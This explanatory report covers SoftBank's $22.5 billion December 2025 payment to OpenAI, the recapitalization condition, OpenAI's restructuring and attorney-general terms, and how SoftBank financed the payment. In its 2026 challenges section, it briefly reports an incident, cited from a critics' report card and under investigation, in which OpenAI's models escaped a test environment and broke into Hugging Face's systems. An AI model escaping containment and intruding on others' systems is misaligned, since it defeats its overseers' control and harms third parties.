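# SoftBank's final $22.5 billion payment into OpenAI, December 2025

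## What SoftBank promised OpenAI in March 2025

On 26 December 2025, SoftBank Group Corp. paid $22.5 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The payment completed an investment the two companies had agreed to on 31 March, and more than half of it depended on OpenAI first changing how it shared out its profits.

SoftBank Group ("SoftBank") is the Tokyo investment company that Masayoshi Son founded and leads. (SoftBank Corp., its listed telecom subsidiary, is a different company.) SoftBank made the investment through SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which a wholly owned British subsidiary manages. Of the $65.8 billion committed to the fund by the end of March 2025, $63.2 billion came from SoftBank and the remaining $2.6 billion from a vehicle that Son controls, according to SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025). Almost all gains and losses on OpenAI would therefore go to SoftBank and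 Son. The fund already had a small position in OpenAI, in which it had invested $2.2 billion since September 2024.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power. OpenAI (2019) called the design "capped-profit". Returns to investors and employees were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

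By 2025 the capped-profit company was OpenAI Global, LLC. The nonprofit controlled it through a chain of intermediate companies, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). The for-profit's operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes, put the duty to OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make money.

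### Why SoftBank wanted to invest

SoftBank gave its reasons for the investment on 1 April 2025, in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It had declared a mission to realise "Artificial Super Intelligence" (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. It regarded OpenAI as the company closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI on a par with humans, which it treats as a milestone towards ASI. In its annual report that summer, *Toward the ASI Era* (2025), SoftBank predicted AGI within a few years and ASI within ten.

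In SoftBank's *Message from Our CEO* (2025), Son told shareholders that he was "going all in" on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that OpenAI was on track to become the most valuable company in the world. He projected that a handful of ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5% of global GDP in ten years' time, and he wanted SoftBank to be one of them.

SoftBank also had a more ordinary financial reason. It measures itself by net asset value, the value of what it owns minus its net debt, and it wanted that number to reflect OpenAI's growth. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, also argued in *Message from Our CFO* (2025) that OpenAI's growth would make Arm, the chip designer SoftBank controls, more valuable, so SoftBank would gain on both holdings. SoftBank was making these arguments to its own shareholders, so they are better evidence of what it hoped for than of what OpenAI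 was worth.

The announcement also tied the investment to Stargate. According to SoftBank and OpenAI's joint release, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the venture planned to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, with SoftBank bearing financial responsibility. OpenAI expected to put about $18 billion of the new funding towards its Stargate commitment, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC (*OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*, carried by NBC Miami).

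### The terms

SoftBank's board approved the transaction on 27 March and left the final terms to Son and Goto. The agreement of 31 March committed SoftBank to invest up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April 2025 (the first closing) and up to $30 billion in December (the second closing).

The price was a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines pre-money valuation as the agreed value of a company before the new investment, and post-money valuation as that value plus the new funds. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) described the same price as $40 billion of funding at a $300 billion post-money valuation. An investor's share is roughly its money divided by the post-money valuation, so each $3 billion would buy about 1% of OpenAI. The $300 billion figure assumes that the whole $40 billion arrives. If only $20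 billion arrived, the post-money valuation would be $280 billion at the same pre-money price.

SoftBank published one pre-money valuation for the deal and no separate price for December. On those terms, it would pay the March price at the end of the year even if OpenAI's value had changed a lot by then. The value did change, and by October an employee share sale had put it at $500 billion, according to *Softbank dumps its entire Nvidia portfolio worth $5.8 billion* (Smith, 2025).

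SoftBank received "convertible interest rights" in OpenAI Global for its money, rather than ordinary shares. Once OpenAI met the condition described below, the rights would be convertible into preferred shares of a new company. If that company went public, the preferred shares would automatically become common stock.

The preferred shares would carry a "1x liquidation preference". *Liquidation Preference*, a glossary entry by the law firm Orrick, defines such a preference as the amount that holders of one class of securities receive before any assets go to holders of a junior class, such as common stock. The "1x" means one times the money invested. If the new company failed and its owners broke it up, an investor that had put in $30 billion would have a claim to $30 billion, after creditors but before common stockholders. The preference gives some protection against losses but does not increase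 the investor's gains if the company does well.

Most of the confusion about the size of the deal comes from syndication, which means passing part of an investment to other investors. SoftBank could syndicate up to $10 billion of the $40 billion. It planned to syndicate the full $10 billion, so it described its "effective" investment as up to $30 billion. In the Bloomberg report *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, Ghaffary (2025) wrote that SoftBank planned to invest $7.5 billion in April, with $2.5 billion from co-investors, and another $22.5 billion by the end of the year, with $7.5 billion from co-investors. Ghaffary named Microsoft, Coatue Management, Altimeter Capital Management and Thrive Capital among the co-investors.

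### The condition

The second closing would reach its full size only if OpenAI Global completed what SoftBank called "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". An economic waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to its investors and owners, including any limits on what each can receive. At OpenAI, investors received returns up to their caps and the nonprofit received the rest. Recapitalizing the waterfall meant replacing those rights, in practice with ordinary equity. The announcement doesn't explain why SoftBank wanted this, but presumably an investor that expects a company to become the most valuable in the world doesn't want its returns capped.

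OpenAI had until the end of 2025, "or in certain circumstances, early 2026", to complete the recapitalization. SoftBank did not specify the circumstances. Its annual report worded the requirement slightly more loosely, as closing conditions "including" the recapitalization, so there were probably other conditions, perhaps routine ones.

Press reports often described the condition as broader than SoftBank's published wording, which covers how profits are shared but not who controls the company. NBC Miami reported that OpenAI had to "restructure into a for-profit entity" by 31 December, and Ghaffary connected the deadline to a plan to make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. The difference mattered because the recapitalization that OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control, as OpenAI's chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

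### The first closing

The April payment did not depend on the recapitalization. OpenAI received its $10 billion on 15 April 2025. Vision Fund 2 paid $8.5 billion of it, with money SoftBank had borrowed from banks, and co-investors paid $1.5 billion. The fund had 90 days to transfer up to $1 billion more of its share to co-investors. By 9 May, SoftBank reported, the split was $8.16 billion from the fund and $1.84 billion from co-investors. By the end of May the fund's share was down to $7.5 billion, according to SoftBank, so it had used the full allowance, and the split matched the one Ghaffary had reported on 1 April.

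None of this changed what OpenAI received. It does explain why accounts from that spring give different figures for SoftBank's first payment.

### The two outcomes

With the April split settled, the published terms are enough to work out what each side stood to pay or receive.

| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| First closing, April | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing, December | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
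| Total for OpenAI | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's own money | up to $30 billion ($7.5 billion + $22.5 billion) | $17.5 billion ($7.5 billion + $10 billion) |
| Co-investors' money | $10 billion, as planned | $2.5 billion |

OpenAI would receive $40 billion if it met the condition, with $30 billion coming from SoftBank and $10 billion from the co-investors. If it missed the deadline, the second closing would shrink by two thirds, which would halve the whole round to $20 billion.

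If the condition failed, SoftBank's own share would be $17.5 billion, a figure calculated from the published terms and not published by SoftBank. Normally, each dollar from a co-investor reduced what SoftBank had to pay. If the condition failed, that would no longer apply to the second closing, and SoftBank would owe the full $10 billion however much others put in, on top of the $7.5 billion it had kept from April. The annual report supports this reading, since SoftBank wrote there that its commitment would in that case be "an additional $10 billion".

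The press usually gave a different number. Ghaffary, citing a person with knowledge of the deal, wrote that SoftBank could cut its total contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, and Smith repeated the $20 billion in November. NBC Miami gave the same figure in an article that carries a correction about SoftBank's minimum investment, so reporters evidently found the terms hard to follow. The comparison most likely mixes two measures. The $30 billion excludes the co-investors' money, whereas the $20 billion is the size of the whole reduced round, including whatever co-investors had supplied in April. Measured consistently, the round would have fallen from $40 billion to $20 billion, and SoftBank's part from $30 billion to $17.5 billion. On 1 April, before any syndication, $20 billion was still a fair figure for the most SoftBank might have to pay if the condition failed.

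Ghaffary's source also described the cut as an option for SoftBank, which would have left it free to pay in full, while the announcement gives only the lower amount. The published terms do not make clear whether SoftBank had that choice, though nothing in them would have prevented the two companies from agreeing a new deal. According to the same source, OpenAI could have looked for other investors to fill the gap. That fits the syndication rule, under which any such money would have come on top of SoftBank's $10 billion.

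### One deal, several totals

News reports describe the 26 December payment as part of a $30 billion, $40 billion or $41 billion deal, and there is a basis for each figure.

SoftBank invested $30 billion of its own money over the two closings, the figure in the headline of Smith's article. The March agreement had a ceiling of $40 billion, including money from co-investors. PYMNTS's headline, *SoftBank Makes Good on $40 Billion OpenAI Investment*, gives the correct size of the commitment, but a reader could easily think SoftBank paid all of it. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that co-investors contributed $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, which brought the total OpenAI received to $41 billion. TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands* uses that total.

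Son's letter to shareholders gives another figure, $32.2 billion, which includes the $2.2 billion that Vision Fund 2 had invested before the March agreement. A report from 2026 that mentions $30 billion may be about a different transaction, because Vision Fund 2 signed a new agreement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, also for $30 billion. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes the new agreement, and its title is almost the same as that of the April 2025 announcement.

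## Whether OpenAI met the condition

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, two months before the deadline, and its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board. This fits the condition SoftBank published, but fits less well with the one many news reports described.

### What the condition required

SoftBank had asked for a recapitalization of OpenAI Global's economic waterfall by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026. Reuters instead described the December payment as "contingent on the AI firm transitioning to a for-profit structure" (*SoftBank approves remaining US$22bil of OpenAI investment*, Free Malaysia Today).

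The condition can't literally have been that OpenAI become a for-profit company, because OpenAI Global already was one. SoftBank called it "the for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI, Inc." in the same sentence that set out the condition. The condition was about profit-sharing, and a nonprofit can keep choosing a company's directors while other owners take most of the profits. SoftBank's terms did not mention OpenAI's board or ask the nonprofit to give up any votes.

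The press wording probably came from OpenAI's plans. When the two companies signed in March 2025, OpenAI still meant to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, so reporters had some reason to treat the funding condition and that plan as the same thing. The full investment agreement is not public and may contain conditions that SoftBank did not announce. But if ending nonprofit control had been one of them, SoftBank could have paid the smaller sum in December. It paid the larger one, so either there was no such condition or SoftBank waived it.

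### From the first plan to the final one

OpenAI's restructuring began before SoftBank's deal. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a for-profit company. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024. Jennings's office said the initial proposal would end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business.

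California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, was investigating too. On 9 April 2025, nine days after OpenAI signed with SoftBank, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

On 5 May, OpenAI gave up the plan to free the business from the nonprofit. The for-profit arm would instead become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would control the new company and own a large block of its shares. Jennings credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May, also mentioned talks with the two offices and consultation with civic leaders. The new plan,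 under which OpenAI would replace the old profit-sharing rights with shares, still fitted SoftBank's published condition.

OpenAI also needed a deal with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Because that claim was so large, it would have been hard to change how profits were distributed without Microsoft's agreement. By 11 September the two companies had a non-binding memorandum, and Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

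Under the final agreement, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, Fortune reported. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the companies' 2019 partnership.

In late October, The Information reported that SoftBank's board had approved the remaining $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring. It cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the decision. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Even if the report was accurate, a conditional approval shows that SoftBank expected OpenAI to complete the restructuring, not that OpenAI had done so.

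California and OpenAI settled their terms in a memorandum dated 27 October. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, and OpenAI announced that the recapitalization was complete.

### Who owned what afterwards

The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | Before | After 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Shares, with no cap |
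| Nonprofit's economic interest | A capped stake, plus everything above the other caps | About 26%, plus a warrant |
| Microsoft's economic interest | Reportedly about 49% of profits | About 27% |
| Employees and other investors | Capped interests | About 47% |
| Control of the company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit, which appoints the board |

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) gives the Foundation's share as about 26%, worth $130 billion, and Fortune put Microsoft's 27% at around $135 billion. Both figures imply that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. Other shareholders hold the remaining 47%.

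OpenAI stated that the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive shares later on set terms, would give it "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that promise in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and objected that OpenAI had not explained what "significant" meant.

On a plain reading, this was the recapitalization SoftBank had asked for. The profit caps were gone, and the nonprofit had exchanged its claim on profits above them for shares. SoftBank treated the condition as met and paid the full amount in December, announcing that it had "fully satisfied its commitment".

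### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments from OpenAI, but neither formally approved it. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest list of the nonprofit's powers over the company. The nonprofit's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. While it holds that stock, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, or creates other stock with a vote on directors.

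These powers do not depend on the 26% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the Class N rights. The memorandum provides for the attorney general to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense, but includes no express veto.

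The safety terms are stricter. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the nonprofit, can halt the release of an AI model even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the nonprofit had to have at least one other director who did not sit on it either. Jennings announced nearly the same terms for Delaware.

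Even so, the mission has somewhat less priority than before. The old operating agreement put it ahead of profit on safety and other matters. On matters other than safety, the new company's directors must balance the mission, the interests of people the company affects and the interests of shareholders, as OpenAI's lawyers explained to Bonta.

California's promise not to object was also conditional. Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's information and representations, including that the recapitalization was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. The promise held only if OpenAI had disclosed all material facts, and Bonta reserved all his rights. Jennings hired Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction, but her announcement doesn't include the firm's valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

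### Did SoftBank's deadline put pressure on the nonprofit?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, a charity, gave up its claim to all profits above the caps when the company it controlled stood to lose up to $20 billion by missing SoftBank's deadline. The deadline put the charity in an uncomfortable negotiating position.

Critics argued that the nonprofit received too small a stake and kept too little real control. Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit would have held over 50% of the shares if the exchange had been made at fair market value, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Tyler Whitmer, Nathan Calvin and three co-authors, writing for Not For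 Private Gain (2026), called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They argued that the caps had limited the influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps had entitled investors to $1 trillion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. If it paid out only $500 billion, investors would have taken all of it under the old rules, while a 26% stake would give the nonprofit $130 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount either way at a payout of about $1.35 trillion. (These figures leave out the warrant, the nonprofit's own capped stake and any dilution from later share sales.) The nonprofit therefore gave up some of the gains from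 an enormous success in return for more money in the ordinary cases, and sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI's answer to the gains it gave up is the warrant, but nobody can value that without knowing how many shares it covers.

None of this proves that investors forced the change. The best evidence of pressure is the letter to Bonta from OpenAI's own lawyers. They wrote that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI could not offer traditional equity, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

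The lawyers presented this as a reason to let the recapitalization go ahead. They noted that Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta and Google planned to spend as much as $65 billion and $75 billion that year. They argued that if OpenAI couldn't compete for capital, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. They also denied that the recapitalization was "a sale or a conversion", because the nonprofit would stay in control.

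SoftBank's terms and OpenAI's letter both show the incentive, but its effect is much harder to establish. OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan three months before it signed with SoftBank, so the idea cannot have come from SoftBank's deadline. The lawyers referred to "recent funding rounds" in the plural, and earlier investors may have wanted a restructuring too. After the SoftBank deal, the plan changed to give the nonprofit more control, and by Jennings's account she and Bonta had a lot to do with that.

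SoftBank and OpenAI's management both wanted the profit caps removed, and they were removed. It seems plausible that the deadline weakened the nonprofit's bargaining position over the size of its stake, because a long delay would have been expensive. But neither the letter nor the attorneys general's documents show that the nonprofit accepted less than it would have without the deadline.

### Challenges in 2026

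The largest legal threat came from Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who had sued in 2024 over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit. OpenAI argued that he had donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

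On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute over timing concerned events well before the recapitalization. Musk contended that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, Daily Journal reported, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit in 2019. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether it was lawful. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

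Several regulators have also opened inquiries, mostly on other subjects. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general is investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. Bonta's office is looking into an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the California agreement.

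The recapitalization has come up mainly in connection with OpenAI's plan to go public. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make sure that OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its unusual governance. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, want the commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. They also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI. None of these inquiries has so far undone the recapitalization.

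OpenAI's record on the attorneys general's terms is mixed. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain judged that the nonprofit still held its power over the board, but rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule on safety because of the Hugging Face incident and others. Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models is some evidence that it uses its powers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, giving it the required second director who does not sit on the company's board about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine directors sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

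If OpenAI broke the California terms, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The dispute would probably not affect SoftBank's payment, because the published condition only required OpenAI to complete the recapitalization by the deadline.

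## Where the $22.5 billion came from

SoftBank paid for the second closing with cash from share sales and borrowing, probably more of it from borrowing. Its published figures show what it raised and spent in 2025 but not which proceeds funded the December payment, though the dates and amounts narrow the possibilities.

### What SoftBank sold and borrowed

The table lists SoftBank's main sources of cash between April and December 2025. Most of the amounts come from SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2026), which covers those nine months.

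| Source of cash | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US, 21.5 million shares | June | about $4.8 billion |
| T-Mobile US, 18.7 million shares | July–September | about $4.4 billion |
| T-Mobile US, 16.7 million shares | October–December | about $3.6 billion |
| Deutsche Telekom, whole holding | April–December | $2.7 billion |
| Nvidia, 32.1 million shares (whole holding) | October | $5.83 billion |
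| Bridge loan for OpenAI | April | $8.5 billion |
| Bridge loan for Ampere, a chip designer | October–December | $6.5 billion |
| Margin loan on Arm shares | December | $11.5 billion |
| Margin loan on SoftBank Corp. shares | December | ¥400 billion (about $2.6 billion) |
| Bonds | April–December | ¥2.4 trillion (about $16 billion) |

Press reports give three different figures for the T-Mobile sales because they cover different periods. Smith's $9.17 billion covers June to September. Narioka and Brown's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet* gives over $3.5 billion for October to December. Together these make about $12.7 billion, SoftBank's own total for the nine months.

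Reuters reported the remaining figure, $4.8 billion, in December without dating the sale. It most likely covers the June sale alone, in which case the $9.17 billion already includes it. SoftBank sold 21.5 million shares in June, so the price would have been about $223 a share. If the $4.8 billion came from the July–September sales instead, the June shares would have sold for only about $203 each, although T-Mobile ended June at $238.

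The $5.83 billion figure for Nvidia covers the whole group. SoftBank's cash flow summary shows $3.5 billion because it leaves out the shares held by SB Northstar, the group's asset management subsidiary.

SoftBank's sales of Deutsche Telekom shares raised much less than the $7.5 billion the holding had been worth in March. SoftBank had covered some of the shares with "collars", contracts that limit both the gain and the loss on a holding, and it settled those contracts by handing over shares, which presumably explains most of the gap. The three sets of sales total about $21.3 billion, the same figure as in AlphaSense's summary of the results, *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*.

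In 2025 SoftBank took out two bridge loans, which are short-term loans that a company plans to replace with more permanent financing. An $8.5 billion loan funded the first closing of its OpenAI investment in April, and a $6.5 billion loan funded its purchase of Ampere, so neither was for the December payment. By the end of December SoftBank had repaid $3 billion of the OpenAI loan, which left $12 billion outstanding on the two.

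The margin loans fit the December payment much better. A margin loan is secured on shares, and the lender may demand more collateral or repayment if the shares fall. According to Munene's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains*, SoftBank had raised the limit on its Arm loan from $13.5 billion to $20 billion, and it drew the remaining $11.5 billion in December. That is just over half of what it paid OpenAI the same month. There is also some evidence that SoftBank intended to use Arm loans for this purpose. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter, who said in October that a $5 billion Arm loan then under negotiation would fund OpenAI.

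IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026) puts the quarter's new margin loans at only $9.1 billion. IFR was probably counting the increase in the two loans' limits ($6.5 billion for Arm and about $2.6 billion for SoftBank Corp.) rather than the roughly $14 billion SoftBank drew.

### The search for cash in December

A week before the payment, SoftBank still seemed to be deciding how to fund it. Wang, Uranaka and Hu (2025), in *SoftBank races to fulfill $22.5 billion funding commitment to OpenAI by year-end*, reported for Reuters on 19 December that OpenAI had not yet received the money but expected it by the end of the year. Their sources said the money could come from the undrawn $11.5 billion on the Arm loan, cash, listed shares, bonds or bridge loans. SoftBank declined to comment.

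The same sources said Son had sharply slowed most other dealmaking at the Vision Fund to save cash for the payment, and that any deal above $50 million needed his explicit approval. SoftBank had also hoped to list PayPay, its payments business, in December, but a US government shutdown delayed the offering. PayPay listed in March 2026, too late to help fund the payment.

SoftBank later disclosed that it did draw the whole $11.5 billion, which supports the most specific part of the story. Its disclosures give less support to the idea that it was short of money, because the parent company had ¥4.2 trillion (about $27 billion) of cash at the end of September, more than the entire payment. At the end of December it still had ¥3.8 trillion, according to Bridge and Nussey, in *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*. SoftBank's policy is to keep enough cash to cover at least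 two years of bond redemptions, so it had a reason to borrow even though it could have paid from its reserves.

SoftBank's longer-term finances looked tighter. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, estimated in November that SoftBank had committed about $113 billion to investments but could fund $58.5 billion, Smith reported. That estimate covered all of SoftBank's plans, including many payments not due in 2025.

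### How the money reached OpenAI

SoftBank Group raised most of this cash, but Vision Fund 2 made the investment. On SoftBank's results call in February 2026, an analyst asked whether the fund had borrowed the $22.5 billion or received new equity from SoftBank. Navneet Govil, finance chief of the companies that manage the Vision Funds, answered that SoftBank had increased its commitment and injected capital, mainly as new preferred equity (SoftBank Group, *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2026).

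SoftBank had borrowed much of the money it put into the fund. The fund received that money as equity, so it did not have to repay it on a schedule, as it would a loan.

Son has a 17.25% interest in the fund's ordinary equity. Govil said that Son does not take part in the preferred equity, so SoftBank supplied the new preferred capital without him. Son had not fully paid for his existing interest, and at the end of December he owed SoftBank $3.1 billion under the co-investment program, including a premium.

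If, as is usual, the fund's ordinary equity receives whatever is left after the preferred equity is paid, Son could still benefit from a large gain on OpenAI without having contributed to the new preferred capital. How much he would get depends on the return the preferred equity earns first, and neither the call nor the February presentation gives that figure.

### Did the Nvidia sale pay for OpenAI?

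Many headlines linked SoftBank's sale of its Nvidia stake to its investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank's executives also made that connection. Goto told investors in November that the OpenAI investment was large and that "we do need to divest our existing portfolio" to finance it, according to ICTbusiness' *SoftBank Turns to AI After Divesting Nvidia Shares*. He added that the decision to sell had "nothing to do with Nvidia itself".

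Son said at a forum in Tokyo on 1 December that he hadn't wanted to sell a single Nvidia share but "just had more need for money to invest into OpenAI" and other opportunities. He "was crying to sell Nvidia shares", Quartz reported.

OpenAI was a stated reason for the sale. But even if every dollar from the Nvidia sale went to OpenAI, the proceeds would have covered only about 26% of the $22.5 billion.

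Nobody can check that assumption, since cash is interchangeable. SoftBank sold the Nvidia shares in October and paid OpenAI at the end of December. In between, it was also buying companies, issuing bonds and repaying loans. About $2.3 billion of the Nvidia sale belonged to SB Northstar, which was buying corporate bonds in the same period. Kazuko Kimiwada, SoftBank's head of accounting, said on the February call that Northstar borrows against its bonds and lends the proceeds to SoftBank Group. Some of the Nvidia money may therefore have been spent on bonds, which Northstar then borrowed against, before any of it reached OpenAI.

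The timing and financing of SoftBank's other large deals that year make it less likely that they used the money from its Nvidia sale. SoftBank bought its $2 billion stake in Intel in September, before it sold its Nvidia shares. The $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere had its own bridge loan, and the $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics business was not due to close until 2026. The OpenAI payment was about 70% of the $32.3 billion that SoftBank invested between October and December, by AlphaSense's count.

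It's fair to say that the Nvidia sale helped pay for SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Sells Nvidia Stake for $5.8 Billion to Fund AI Bets* (2025) described the proceeds more cautiously than most coverage did, as help for SoftBank's AI investments in general. The Arm loan was probably a more important source of money for the December payment, since it was about twice as large as the Nvidia sale and SoftBank drew it that same month.

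### The effect on SoftBank's debt

Narioka and Brown reported that SoftBank and its subsidiaries added $27 billion of debt between October and December, compared with the $10.1 billion that IFR says SoftBank raised from share sales. The debt figure covers the whole group, including businesses unrelated to OpenAI, so it doesn't measure what the payment cost, but it suggests that borrowing contributed more than share sales.

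SoftBank prefers to judge its borrowing by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Its LTV rose from 16.5% at the end of September to 20.6% at the end of December. SoftBank's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in extraordinary circumstances.

SoftBank leaves some of its largest loans out of the ratio, including the $20 billion it had borrowed against its Arm shares, because they are "nonrecourse". If the borrower fails to repay, the lender can take the pledged shares but can't pursue SoftBank Group for the rest.

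That limits SoftBank's losses, but Arm is one of its most valuable holdings and central to its AI plans. In a crisis, SoftBank would probably put up more collateral to keep the shares, even if it had no legal duty to, and that would use up cash it needed elsewhere.

SoftBank's LTV of 20.6% at the end of December excludes the $20 billion Arm loan. With the loan included, the ratio would be between 26% and 29%, depending on whether SoftBank had already deducted the loan from the value of its holdings. Either result is above the 25% limit. This is a rough calculation, not a figure from SoftBank. It uses SoftBank's net asset value of ¥30.9 trillion, which, with an LTV of 20.6%, implies net debt of about ¥8 trillion and holdings of about ¥39 trillion.

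If SoftBank had borrowed $5.83 billion instead of raising it by selling its Nvidia shares, its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) would have been about 22%, based on the same figures. It could have paid OpenAI without the sale and stayed within its policy, though with less room for the investments it planned next.

SoftBank's hybrid bonds combine features of debt and equity, and the company counts only half their value as debt. When an analyst asked why, "since it is still debt", Goto replied that the rating agencies do the same. At a briefing the same day, another analyst asked about the large project loans that SoftBank's data centers would add to its balance sheet. In SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY25 Investor Briefing Q&A* (2026), Goto answers that whether a loan appears on the balance sheet is a separate issue from whether lenders have recourse, and that clearly nonrecourse debt would raise "no material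 credit concerns".

IFR quoted a former SoftBank employee who called Son "a gambler" and saw "very little financial rigour" in his investments. Goto told reporters that being able to raise money was not a good enough reason to invest it, and that SoftBank had to keep its finances sound.

Goto also acknowledged that the 25% limit is an internal policy, not a promise to lenders. If LTV temporarily exceeded it, he said, SoftBank would explain how it planned to bring the ratio down, for example by repaying debt, selling assets or using nonrecourse financing. Nonrecourse financing would lower the ratio without reducing the group's total debt, so both numbers are worth checking.

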